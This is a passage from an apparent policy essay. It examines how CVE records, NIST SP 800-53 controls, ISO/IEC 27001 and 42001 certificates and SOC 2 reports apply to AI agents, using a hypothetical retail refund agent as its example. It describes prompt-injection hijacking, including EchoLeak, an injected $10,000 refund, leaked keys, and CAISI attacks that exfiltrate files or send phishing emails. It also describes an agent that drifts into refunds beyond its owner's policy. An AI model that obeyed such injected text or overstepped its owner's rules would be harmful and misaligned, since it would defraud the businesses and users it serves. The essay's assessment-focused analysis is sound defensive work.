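The maker also has to decide which reports count as vulnerabilities. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* describes three flaws that its researchers reported in MCP servers and a related AI platform. Two received public vulnerability records, and Microsoft rejected the third as intended behavior. If a customer reported that the agent had refunded her 45 days after delivery without asking for the goods back, the maker could give the same answer, because the agent had permission to pay her.

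### EchoLeak

The sixth goal concerns those public records. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is a numbered public entry for one vulnerability, which lets customers, researchers and security tools all refer to the same flaw. Signatories promise to state the type of weakness and the affected product accurately, and to publish timely records for at least some serious vulnerabilities.

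In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. The flaw could let an outsider obtain confidential data from Copilot without any user clicking. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported that Microsoft had already fixed it, that customers didn't need to do anything, and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

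Microsoft went further than the pledge required. The minimum covers critical or high-impact vulnerabilities that either need a customer to install a patch or have evidence of active exploitation, and EchoLeak met neither condition. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* shows that the CVE record carries a tag for services that only the maker hosts. The minimum would likewise not cover such flaws in most agents sold as cloud services. The refund agent's maker could find the flaw that allows the injected refund before any attacker did, fix it on its own servers, publish nothing and still meet the pledge.

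The EchoLeak record also shows that the existing fields suit agents poorly. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies the flaw as command injection, the same label that covers much of the MCP software. According to the history in yack.one's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the label changed on February 20, 2026 to a broader category for injection in general. That category refers to a failure to neutralise "special elements", such as the quotation marks that make SQL injection possible, but an injected prompt can consist entirely of ordinary words.

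This matters for the third goal too, because CISA suggests that makers track a class of vulnerability by counting their CVEs of each type. When EchoLeak's label changed, Microsoft's total for command injection fell by one, although no product became safer. Two more information-disclosure flaws in Copilot's business chat received the command-injection label in August 2025, in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53774* (2025). A customer could not tell from the short public descriptions whether these flaws had the same cause as EchoLeak, and so could not tell whether Microsoft was reducing the class or repeating it.

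Zabierek and Lord want software makers to be accountable for the quality of the vulnerability records they create. CISA published a plan for better records in September 2026, but Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts were sceptical, partly because the plan left problems with software identifiers unaddressed. Hosted agents add to those problems. The entry for EchoLeak at GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, names the product but gives no version number, and a retailer would also struggle to find out which version of an agent it had been using on a given day.

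### A public record for bad judgement

EchoLeak suited the system in one important respect, which was that it exposed confidential data to an attacker. The usual severity score for a CVE depends on how much an attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability, and on how easy the attack is. Intruder's version of the EchoLeak record gives high harm to confidentiality and none to the other two, for a score of 7.5 out of 10. (INCIBE gives 9.3, so even this case left room for disagreement.)

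Under the same formula, with the settings for ease of attack unchanged, the injected refund scores 9.1 if the leaked keys count as high harm to confidentiality and the false payment as high harm to integrity. The overgenerous refund scores zero if it harms none of confidentiality, integrity and availability. If an assessor counts a refund against policy as a minor loss of integrity, it scores 5.3, which is medium severity. But the settings for ease of attack describe what an attacker needs, such as a network connection or a password, and the overgenerous refund has no attacker.

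A CVE for the overgenerous refund would also help other customers little. The failure came from the combination of one retailer's target and its loose limits, and another shop using the same agent with a different target might never see it. A CVE works best when everyone with the same product has the same flaw and can apply the same fix.

Some cases fall in between, such as when a customer falsely claims that her parcel arrived smashed and the agent believes her. This involves an attacker and a loss, but a human clerk might believe her too, and retailers call that fraud. The argument for a CVE is stronger if a single phrase makes the agent believe anybody, in every shop that uses the agent, because the maker could then reproduce the fault, fix it and warn its customers. Bad judgement can probably get a public CVE record when an outsider can trigger it reliably, but hardly ever when the agent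 makes the mistake on its own.

### Evidence of intrusions

The seventh goal is to include in the basic product the logs customers need to discover and investigate an intrusion. CISA's examples include logins, changes to settings, and the creation of "business-relevant data", which would cover refunds. For cloud services, CISA suggests keeping logs for a set period, such as six months, at no extra charge.

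This goal applies directly to an agent and is perhaps the most useful of the seven. However, CISA's list leaves out the inputs and tool requests that Díaz and colleagues want in an agent's logs. Without them, someone investigating a refund caused by prompt injection would see a valid login and a $10,000 payment, but not why the agent paid.

The goal doesn't cover the overgenerous refund because nobody intruded. Six months of payment records would still show when the late refunds began and how much they cost.

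### Agents in CISA's guidance and signatories' reports

CISA has applied the secure-by-design principle to AI outside the pledge. In 2023 it argued that AI is software and that its makers should build it that way, and in 2026 it joined allied agencies in issuing guidance on agents. The pledge still has its original seven goals and doesn't mention AI.

No signatory seems to have reported progress on an agent under the pledge. The report titles on CISA's June 2025 list cover subjects such as passkeys, audit logs and multi-factor authentication, and none mentions AI or agents. Microsoft's *INTERN(al) MSRC variant hunting* (2025) describes how its security response team, after receiving a report of one flaw, checks whether other services have similar ones. This work extends to MCP and is close to what the third goal calls for, but Microsoft didn't present it as progress on the pledge.

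## NIST's security controls and the planned overlay for agents

NIST's control catalogue has a family of controls for limiting what an account can do after it logs in, while CISA's pledge has no goal for this. An assessor can test these controls on a working agent. NIST also plans to publish a version of the catalogue for agents, but no draft seems to have appeared yet.

### How the catalogue works

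NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually known as SP 800-53, is 492 pages long. It has twenty families of controls, such as Access Control, Incident Response and Personnel Security. Each control has a code, such as AC-6 for least privilege, the sixth control in the Access Control family. Many controls also have optional enhancements, numbered in brackets. For example, AC-3(2) adds a second approver to AC-3, access enforcement. In the latest release, from August 2025, NIST added three entries, none specific to AI.

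An organisation uses only part of the catalogue. It first gives a system three ratings, each low, moderate or high, for how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The highest rating determines the system's baseline, a starting set of controls that NIST publishes in a companion volume. The moderate baseline has nearly 300 entries, including enhancements. The organisation then tailors the baseline by removing controls that don't apply, adding others and filling in blanks, such as how often someone must review logs.

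A retailer rating its refund agent would consider leaked access keys and false payments, because they harm confidentiality and integrity. It could easily leave out money lost through refunds the agent had permission to make. The agent might then get a weaker baseline than the possible losses justify.

An overlay saves organisations some of this tailoring. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and guidance. The AI overlays are voluntary, and NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

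Another companion volume, which NIST (2022) updated to match the current catalogue, sets out the examinations, interviews and tests for each control. The online notes in *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* list what an assessor can check with these methods: written specifications, technical mechanisms, people, and activities such as making backups.

When NIST released the draft of that volume, it wrote that assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results" or paperwork. The assessor should find out whether a control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. Producing the desired outcome is the most demanding of these tests for an agent, but it covers only what that control is meant to achieve. An access control that keeps the refund agent out of the payroll passes, even if the agent is issuing improper refunds.

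NIST's catalogue covers human errors, natural disasters and structural failures as well as attacks, so its stated scope doesn't exclude the overgenerous refund.

### Three frameworks with similar names

Companies also cite three other NIST frameworks, which are easy to confuse with the catalogue. The Cybersecurity Framework describes the results a security programme should achieve and leaves the choice of controls to the company. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, gives its six functions as Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), a preliminary draft from December 2025, applies the Cybersecurity Framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, covers AI risks in general, including unfair and unreliable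 systems as well as insecure ones. (NIST's older Risk Management Framework, without "AI" in the name, is the process for selecting, assessing and monitoring controls from the catalogue.)

The overgenerous refund fits best under the AI Risk Management Framework, since an agent that ignores its owner's refund policy is unreliable whether or not anyone attacks it. But that framework has no baselines or control-by-control assessment procedures like the catalogue's, so an auditor would have much less to test the agent against.

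### The overlay project

NIST (2025) announced the AI overlays in August 2025 with a concept paper. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, named after the project's original acronym, gives the practical argument for them. Many organisations already use SP 800-53 and have processes for assessing its controls, and the security of an AI system is closely tied to that of the computers it runs on. NIST proposed overlays for five use cases:

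- using generative AI, such as a chatbot
- using predictive AI, such as a program that screens job applications
- using a single agent
- using several agents that work together
- developing AI systems

In January 2026, NIST (2026) set out the order of publication in an annotated outline for a workshop. An introductory volume (IR 8605) comes first, followed by volumes on predictive AI (IR 8605A), generative AI (IR 8605B) and controls for developers (IR 8605C). The last volume, IR 8605D, covers both agent use cases. NIST intended to release drafts of the first two volumes by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended on June 30, and to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

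NIST appears to be behind schedule. It had hoped to issue a first public draft in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. At the start of December 2026, the project page still showed only the concept paper and the January outline, and no volume seems to have a public draft. A supplier that claims its agent complies with NIST's agent overlay is therefore citing a document that nobody outside NIST can check. The supplier could honestly claim to have done its own tailoring of SP 800-53 for the agent.

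### An overlay built from attacks

The outline covers predictive AI, but it shows the method NIST plans to use for the whole series. NIST starts with its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and matches the attacks to controls in the catalogue. It assumes that the organisation already has the moderate baseline and adds guidance for the use case. Each entry in the overlay ends with the codes of the attacks it addresses.

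The outline's guidance on least privilege already lists AI agents among the "non-human identities" whose access an organisation should limit. NIST also recommends separate, unshared identities for automated services. Some of the other guidance will need work before it suits agents. For example, one entry recommends checking incoming data for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This check could catch a database command in a customer's message, but not a prompt injection in ordinary English.

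NIST is also updating the taxonomy. On November 9, Hamin and four co-authors (2026) released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they happen. NIST's announcement (2026) focuses on attacks on agents, which have their own index for the first time. Comments are due by December 18.

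The index is useful for compliance because other documents can cite an attack by its code. In slides on the 2025 edition, Vassilev, a NIST scientist and co-author, mentions that an index makes it easier for industry to build products that check compliance. The January outline uses the 2025 codes, and NIST will presumably use the new ones in the agent volume.

A retailer should easily find the injected refund in such an index. The overgenerous refund involves no attacker, so there are no attacker goals or capabilities to file it under, and if a control helped only against that failure, its entry would have no attack code at the end. This seems to me the most important limitation of the planned overlay, and it comes from NIST's method rather than the catalogue, which has a broader scope.

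NIST has shown signs that it may look beyond attacks. One entry in the outline covers minor configuration changes that can introduce bias or make a model less accurate, though it too cites an attack code. NIST also asked reviewers to identify gaps and propose controls that the catalogue lacks. In the same month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public about models that nobody has compromised but that may still "pursue misaligned objectives", MeriTalk reported. One reply, *Agent Security RFI*, argued that organisations now have to trust a system's judgment as well as its execution. However, CAISI asked about such models as a threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability, so the overgenerous refund is still hard to place.

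### The injected refund, control by control

Until NIST publishes the overlay for agents, a retailer has to choose its own controls from the catalogue. Suppose it chooses five to deal with the injected refund, and an assessor then checks them.

**Access enforcement (AC-3)** requires the system to enforce the permissions that the retailer has approved. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of the catalogue, notes that enforcement can happen within an application as well as across a whole system, so rules in the agent's payment gateway would count. The assessor would compare the list of approved permissions with the database settings. She would then use the agent's own credentials to try to read the payroll and to pay $10,000 on a $149 order. She should send these requests directly to the database and gateway, bypassing the model, to find out what an attacker could do after having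 manipulated the model.

**Least privilege (AC-6)** concerns whether the permissions themselves are sensible. If the retailer has approved a limit of $50,000 per refund and the gateway enforces it, the agent passes AC-3. Under AC-6, someone must also justify giving that limit to an agent that refunds shoes. According to STIG Viewer, the control covers "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)", and an agent is such a process. The assessor would compare each permission with the agent's job, interview whoever approved it, and search the logs for permissions the agent has never used. She would also ask why the code the agent writes can read the server's access keys. Removing the keys from that environment would prevent a message from persuading the agent to print them.

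**Input validation (SI-10)** is the most awkward of the five to apply to the agent. It requires the system to check that input is valid, for instance that it has the right format and falls within an acceptable range. On an ordinary refund form, the assessor could type letters into the amount field and see whether the form rejects them. But the agent's main input is a message from a customer, and almost any text is a valid message, so checks on length and file type won't distinguish a complaint from an injected instruction.

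SI-10 works much better one step later, if the retailer treats the model's output as untrusted input. The model's request to the gateway contains an order number and an amount. The gateway can check that the order exists, that it belongs to this customer and that the amount is no more than the customer paid. An assessor can test these checks with a few dozen made-up requests, and should be wary if the retailer's only evidence for SI-10 is a filter that looks for suspicious phrases.

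Under **event logging (AU-2)**, the retailer decides which events to record and explains why they would be enough for a later investigation. Conventional software would normally record logins, payments and changes to permissions. An agent's log also needs the messages the agent read and the requests it sent to its tools. A good test is to plant a harmless injected instruction in a test copy of the agent, then ask an employee who doesn't know about the instruction to work out from the log why the agent acted as it did. If the employee can find a resulting payment but not the instruction that led to it, the retailer isn't recording the right events.

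**Incident handling (IR-4)** covers preparation, detection, containment, eradication and recovery. The assessor would read the response plan and watch the staff rehearse it. The staff should be able to suspend the agent, replace the leaked keys, try to recover the payment and search other customers' messages for the same text. Eradication is only partly possible, because the retailer can block the message and tighten the gateway but can't fix the model's underlying weakness.

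If all five controls work, the attacker can't get the keys or the $10,000, but he may still trick the agent into refunding $149 he isn't owed. A retailer can tolerate that loss because it already loses similar amounts to dishonest customers. A similar failure would be harder to accept if the agent were approving mortgages.

### Agent identity

These controls are much weaker if the system can't tell an agent's actions from a person's. If the agent uses an employee's login, the gateway applies her permissions and the log shows her name. NIST has taken up this problem in a series of blog posts. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued in August for giving agents a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026) followed in October with principles for the systems that manage those identities. Blog posts don't add requirements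 to the catalogue, so an assessor would still work from the existing controls.

Giving the refund agent its own account solves only part of the problem. It can be unclear who the user is when an agent is "acting on behalf of users." When a customer asks for a refund, the agent responds to her request but uses the retailer's authority to pay her. If the gateway checks only the agent's identity, a customer might persuade the agent to look up someone else's order, because the agent is allowed to read all of them. Security specialists call a program tricked into misusing its authority a confused deputy, a problem that predates AI agents by decades.

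The retailer could have software outside the model's control attach the customer's verified account number to every request the agent makes, and have the gateway check both the agent's identity and the customer's. The assessor should log in as one customer, ask the agent about another customer's order, and ask it to approve a refund to another customer's card.

### The overgenerous refund and controls for insiders

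As with Google's safeguards, an assessor would probably pass all five controls even while the agent was making overgenerous refunds. Incident handling would not begin because nobody would have noticed an incident.

This may not even be an incident. US federal law on information security defines an incident as an event that endangers confidentiality, integrity or availability without lawful authority, or that violates a law, a security policy or procedure, or an acceptable use policy. A refund policy is none of these, but the retailer could change that with little effort by writing its refund rules into an acceptable use policy for the agent. NIST may also broaden its guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a summary of a May workshop with more than 400 participants, counts harms from malfunction and unintended actions among AI incidents and lists an update of the incident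 response guidelines as future work. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) had already linked advice on agents that exceed their instructions to entries in the Cybersecurity Framework.

The catalogue's controls for insiders better match what the refund agent does. The access and training controls below are in the catalogue's first few families. Rules of behaviour come under Planning, and sanctions come under Personnel Security.

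| Control | With an employee | With the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of behaviour (PL-4) | She reads the rules and agrees to follow them before she gets access | The agent can receive the rules, but its agreement is no evidence that it will follow them |
| Separation of duties (AC-5) | Nobody controls every step of a sensitive process | Carries over well |
| Dual authorisation (AC-3(2)) | Two people must approve certain actions | Carries over if the second approver is independent |
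| Monitoring for atypical usage (AC-2(12)) | Unusual activity on her account triggers an alert | Carries over if the alert measures breaches of the refund policy |
| Insider threat training (AT-2(2)) | She learns to recognise and report warning signs in colleagues | Useful for the staff who supervise the agent |
| Sanctions (PS-8) | A formal process deals with people who break the rules | Doesn't carry over |

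Rules of behaviour don't transfer easily to agents, even though the retailer can paste its refund policy into the system prompt. For an employee, the assessor would normally look for a signed acknowledgement. The signature has some value because the employee understands that she could lose her job, and she can't later claim that nobody told her the rules. An agent's acknowledgement gives the assessor little assurance, because an agent will acknowledge any rules it receives, and the agent in the overgenerous refund example had a written policy all along.

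A test of the agent's behaviour would be better evidence. The retailer could prepare 200 invented requests, including some honest ones made 45 days after delivery, and count how many refunds break the policy. The test has to include the satisfaction target, because that target led the agent to break the policy. It should also include feedback from earlier refunds, since the agent's refunds became more generous gradually and it might follow the policy on its first day.

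A test like this fits under the catalogue's quality metrics enhancement, SA-15(1), which requires developers to set measurable standards. NIST's January outline adds that organisations shouldn't deploy a model until it meets them. NIST's examples concern the reliability of training data and algorithms, and resilience against known attacks. But the organisation defines its own metrics, so the retailer could set a limit of one refund against policy in 200 test cases. That metric would be voluntary, though, so an assessor couldn't fault a retailer that measured only resistance to attacks.

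Separation of duties transfers best to agents, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The warehouse scan provides this separation as long as the agent can't write to the system that records returns. The assessor can check this by trying to enter a return with the agent's credentials.

When a retailer has a second AI agent approve the first one's refunds, I doubt that this should count as separation of duties if both agents run on the same model. Two dishonest employees have to take the risk of finding each other and agreeing on a plan, whereas two copies of a model might make the same mistake without any contact, especially if the retailer gives both the same satisfaction target. Human duties need separating too, so a manager whose bonus depends on satisfaction scores shouldn't be the only person reviewing the refunds that raise them.

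Monitoring for atypical usage depends on what the retailer considers typical. Suppose that refunds after the 30-day window rise steadily from none to 20% of all refunds over ten weeks. Software that compares each week with the one before would detect a change of only two percentage points each time and might never raise an alert. An alert that counts refunds outside the window would go off in the first week. To set up that alert, though, the retailer needs to know which rule the agent might break, and it will think of the 30-day window sooner than a gradual increase in the agent's sympathy for customers with damaged parcels.

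The control on sanctions has no sensible equivalent for agents. It applies to individuals who break security or privacy policies, and works partly by deterring others. A retailer can suspend its agent, change the satisfaction target or switch to another model, but these are repairs, which the catalogue covers under other controls. The retailer can discipline the employee responsible for the agent, but this is only fair if she neglected a clear duty. Her rules of behaviour could require her to read a sample of refunds every week. By signing them she would accept that duty, and the assessor could check whether she had done the reading.

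### The hijacking tests

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, shows how quickly an assessment of an agent can become misleading. It describes tests on agents that used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model is long out of date, but at the time it was one of the best at resisting prompt injection on AgentDojo, a set of tests from researchers at ETH Zurich.

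AgentDojo provides simulated environments for office work, travel, Slack messaging and banking. In each test, the agent receives a legitimate task from its user and encounters data containing hidden malicious instructions. The hijacking succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. CAISI fixed faults in the existing tests and added more serious attacks, such as getting the agent to run a program from an untrusted website, send out all of the user's cloud files, or email phishing links to everyone the user was meeting.

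CAISI then brought in red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to help develop attacks for this model. The team developed the attacks using only office tasks and tested them on other office tasks it had set aside. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

An assessor who correctly ran a respectable public test using only the existing attacks would have reported the 11%. That figure would have been accurate for those attacks but badly wrong as an estimate of what a determined attacker could do. This is a problem for the quality metrics in the January outline, which mention resilience against known attack types. A model could comfortably meet such a metric and soon afterward fail against a new type of attack.

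Repeated attempts also make hijacking more likely to succeed. Across five malicious tasks, CAISI hijacked the agent in 57% of single attempts, and the average success rate rose to 80% when it made 25 attempts at each task. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded on all five tasks. The 80% figure suggests that nearly every attempt at some tasks failed, so the average is a poor estimate of the success rate for any one task. CAISI recommends looking at tasks separately for this reason, and because sending a harmless email is much less serious than running a malicious program. A retailer should likewise measure leaked keys and undeserved refunds separately.

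Agents running on newer models can still be hijacked. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which followed about a year later, reports on a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and more capable models weren't always more secure, so an assessor can't assume that upgrading the model makes an agent safer.

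Some of the attacks worked across many models and situations. Attacks that succeeded against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A retailer that runs its agent on a cheaper, less robust model could therefore be compromised by an attack devised for a more robust one, even if nobody had studied the retailer.

### What a one-off assessment can show

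In May 2026, Vassilev published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. It builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Vassilev's proof puts guardrails in place of axioms and shows that adding one for each successful attack still leaves other attacks that work. The proof doesn't provide a way to find them. NIST presented the proof as a reason to replace "one and done" security with constant red-teaming, regular updates, and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly.

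Vassilev told NIST that every defense around an AI system potentially has a prompt that can defeat it. The difficulty he describes comes from using a finite set of rules to judge human language, which has limitless ways of hiding harmful intent. The refund agent's gateway limits refunds to the order total without judging language, so its limit still holds. I think the proof is a much bigger problem for a guardrail that has to decide whether a customer's story is an attack.

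SP 800-53 already allows for repeated checks through continuous monitoring (CA-7) and penetration testing (CA-8), in which specialists attack a system with permission. An enhancement to CA-8 covers red team exercises. The organisation decides how often to test, so a retailer that writes "annually" complies with the control as written. In its January outline, NIST suggests that organisations scan for vulnerabilities when they deploy a system, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals that depend on the risk. The same schedule would be a sensible minimum for hijacking tests.

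An assessor could state in her report how long each result is likely to last. The test of the $149 limit stays valid until someone changes the gateway or the permissions behind it. The test of whether the agent follows the refund policy needs repeating whenever the retailer changes the model, the system prompt or the satisfaction target. A hijacking test can go out of date even if the retailer changes nothing, because attackers keep finding new prompts.

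## ISO certificates, SOC 2 reports and outside evaluators

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is valid for three years, far longer than the results of a hijacking test. It can last that long because the auditor certifies the company's process for managing risk, and that process need not change when the company replaces its agent's model.

### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate

Suppose the software company that sells the refund agent wants a certificate to show retailers. It first chooses the scope, which is the part of its business the certificate will cover. If the scope is "hosting of the order-management platform" and a different team runs the agent, the auditor may never examine the agent. A retailer who sees only the ISO logo on the company's website wouldn't know this.

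In the next step, the risk assessment, the company lists what could go wrong with the information in scope, estimates how likely and how serious each event is, and gives each risk an owner. It can then reduce a risk, avoid it by dropping the activity, share it with an insurer or supplier, or accept it.

The company chooses security controls to reduce risks and compares them with Annex A, a reference list at the back of the standard. APNIC's *A comprehensive guide to achieving ISO/IEC 27001:2022 certification* (2024) counts around 93 controls in the annex, grouped as organisational, people, physical and technological. None is specific to AI agents, but those on access rights, logging and suppliers apply readily to the refund agent. The company records which of these controls it uses, and why it has left out the rest, in a statement of applicability. A retailer should ask for this document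 because it is much more informative than the certificate.

After an internal audit, an outside certification body audits the company in two stages. Stage 1 is mostly a review of documents. In Stage 2, according to the audit firm Schellman, the auditor evaluates whether the company's practices and security controls are effective and meet both the standard and the company's own requirements. For the refund agent, the auditor might ask for the last four reviews of its database permissions, find out who did them, and check that the company removed the permissions the reviewers marked as unnecessary. The auditor returns every year for a smaller surveillance audit, and the company needs another full audit before the certificate expires.

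The company seeking certification, not the auditor, decides how much risk is acceptable. Cloud Security Alliance's *Let's Go Back to the Basics* points out that a certified organisation may have very few security controls, because it can accept most of its risks, document the decisions and still pass. The maker of the agent could record that a customer's message might trigger a $10,000 refund, have a director accept the risk, and do nothing else. A good auditor would probably question that decision, but if it followed the company's own criteria for accepting risks, she would have little basis for refusing the certificate.

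### ISO/IEC 42001 and harm without an attacker

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the management system standard for AI. It has the same basic structure as ISO/IEC 27001, and its certificates also last three years with yearly surveillance audits, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). But it covers AI risks in general, so a company can't exclude a failure from its risk assessment just because no attacker was involved.

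The standard has few provisions specific to agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies only one "agentic hook", a requirement that a company consider a system's degree of autonomy when it assesses risk. A certified company must therefore at least have documented that its system takes actions, but it doesn't have to limit what the system can do.

The bigger difference from ISO/IEC 27001 is the AI system impact assessment, in which the company considers its system's consequences for individuals, groups and society. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance on doing one. Its contents list includes directly affected parties, benefits and harms, and "AI system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse". Failures come first in that heading, so harm that an agent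 does on its own clearly belongs in the assessment.

The impact assessment works better for wrongly refused refunds than for overgenerous ones. If a retailer told its agent to reduce the cost of refunds, the agent might start refusing customers who were entitled to their money. No attacker would be involved and no data would leak, but an impact assessment is meant to find this kind of harm to customers. An overgenerous refund benefits the customer at the retailer's expense. The maker could still include the retailer among the affected parties, but an assessor looking for harm to the public could easily overlook the retailer's loss.

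*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) is more critical, arguing that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation, whereas the European standard being drafted for the AI Act manages risk to people outside it. This contrast seems too strong, given ISO/IEC 42001's impact assessment. But the company decides what to do about the harms it finds, and it may well care more about its own losses than about other people's. When a retailer runs its own refund agent, the two concerns coincide, since every overgenerous refund costs the retailer money.

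Like ISO/IEC 27001, the AI standard certifies a process. A certificate doesn't show that any particular system is "safe, lawful or fair", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* puts it.

The certificate has nevertheless had some legal value. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that Colorado's original AI Act recognised ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a basis for a legal defence. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

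### Two newer standards

The value of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate depends on the body that issues it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). It adds rules on competence and rigour to a general standard for certification bodies. BSI, the UK's national standards body, promoted the new standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI had issued certificates before these rules existed, including one to KPMG Australia. A retailer checking an early certificate should therefore ask which rules the auditor followed.

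The other new standard, ISO/IEC 27090, covers security threats to AI systems. ISO (2026) published it on October 14, 2026. It is guidance, so a company can use it to improve its risk assessment but can't get a certificate for following it.

The security consultancy IsecT reports on its page *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026) that the standard gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. A team assessing the refund agent should find the injected refund covered there. IsecT criticises the standard for largely disregarding accidental causes such as design flaws and bugs, and for concentrating on threats to the system's owner more than to users or third parties. The overgenerous refund would not fit the standard, just as it does not fit NIST's index of attacks.

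### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report is a long document about a particular service, written for customers and usually shared under a confidentiality agreement. The accounting firm that writes it applies criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

A Type I report covers a single date. The auditor considers whether the company has described its system fairly and whether its security controls, as designed, would meet the criteria. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists each test with its result. If the agent's maker says it reviews the agent's permissions every quarter, a Type I auditor can confirm that the company has a procedure for doing so. A Type II auditor would ask for records of the reviews and report any quarter without one.

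Security is the only compulsory category in a SOC 2 report. The maker can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity, which covers whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. Processing integrity is the most interesting for an agent. For example, a refund 45 days after delivery is hard to describe as valid if the maker has promised to apply a 30-day limit. However, the maker chooses which optional categories to include and what to promise, and it has no reason to include processing integrity if it expects its agent to fail.

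Two other parts of the report matter to a retailer. One lists the safeguards that customers must operate themselves, which could include setting the spending cap and choosing the agent's targets. The other lists outside suppliers whose security controls the auditor did not test. If the agent runs on another company's model, that company may well be on this list, and the retailer would need a second report to learn about its controls.

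### Certificates at the large AI companies

By mid-2025, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft had each announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Microsoft's covered Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and Anthropic's covered its AI management system. OpenAI had a SOC 2 Type II report on its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. Companies add products to the scope of these certificates and reports over time, so a buyer should check that the current scope statement names the product.

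Whether an agent falls inside one of these scopes depends largely on who built it. An agent included in Copilot is plausibly part of the product Microsoft had certified. A refund agent that a software company builds on Anthropic's or OpenAI's API is that company's own system, so the model provider's auditor would not have seen its refund rules, database permissions or satisfaction target.

This can cause honest misunderstandings. The software company could truthfully write "built on an ISO/IEC 42001 certified platform" in its sales material even if no auditor had ever looked at the refund agent.

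### The two refunds in an audit

If the agent is in scope, an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor would check that the maker had identified the risk of an injected refund, chosen a treatment and carried it out. She would see evidence of a spending cap if the maker had chosen one. She probably wouldn't send the agent a malicious message, because the standard doesn't require her to attack anything.

The retailer would learn less than she did. The certificate lists the company's name, the scope, the standard and the dates. The retailer can infer from these that the maker has a working process for handling security risks, which is worth knowing, but can't tell whether a spending cap exists or how large it is.

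In a good Type II report, the retailer could read that the gateway rejects any refund above the order total, and that it refused an excessive refund the auditor submitted. One attempt may be enough to test a fixed rule, as long as the auditor also checks that nobody changed the rule during the audit period. This is strong evidence that the agent can't pay out $10,000 on a $149 order, but it doesn't show whether a stranger's message can manipulate the agent into a smaller payment.

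If the injected refund happened anyway, the maker would not necessarily lose its certificate. At the next surveillance visit, the auditor would ask whether staff had recorded the incident, found the cause and corrected it, and might judge the company well managed if they had.

The overgenerous refund would probably go unnoticed in an ISO/IEC 27001 audit, because the agent uses its own permissions and no information leaks. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has more reason to ask about it, and could check whether the maker considered the agent's autonomy and what might happen when a customer gives it a satisfaction target. But if the risk assessment mentions the problem and someone has accepted the risk, the company conforms to the standard.

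A SOC 2 auditor testing processing integrity could catch an AI agent's improper refunds by comparing a sample of refunds with the written policy. Suppose she draws 25 refunds from a full year, and for ten weeks of that year, one in ten of the agent's refunds broke the policy. If refund volume was steady, about 1.9% of the year's refunds were improper, and her chance of drawing at least one is about 38% (1 − 0.981^25). Her chance would be better if she focused on refunds paid more than 30 days after delivery, which a database query can find in seconds, but she would first have to suspect that kind of problem.

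Even then, the maker's report might not cover the failure, because the retailer chose the satisfaction target. The maker can reasonably treat choosing a sensible target as one of the customer's responsibilities, which would be listed in the report.

### Does compliance make companies more secure?

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) assumed that a company complies perfectly and looked for what could still go wrong. They chose three US standards, none of them an ISO standard, that cover federal tax information, credit card payments and the electric grid.

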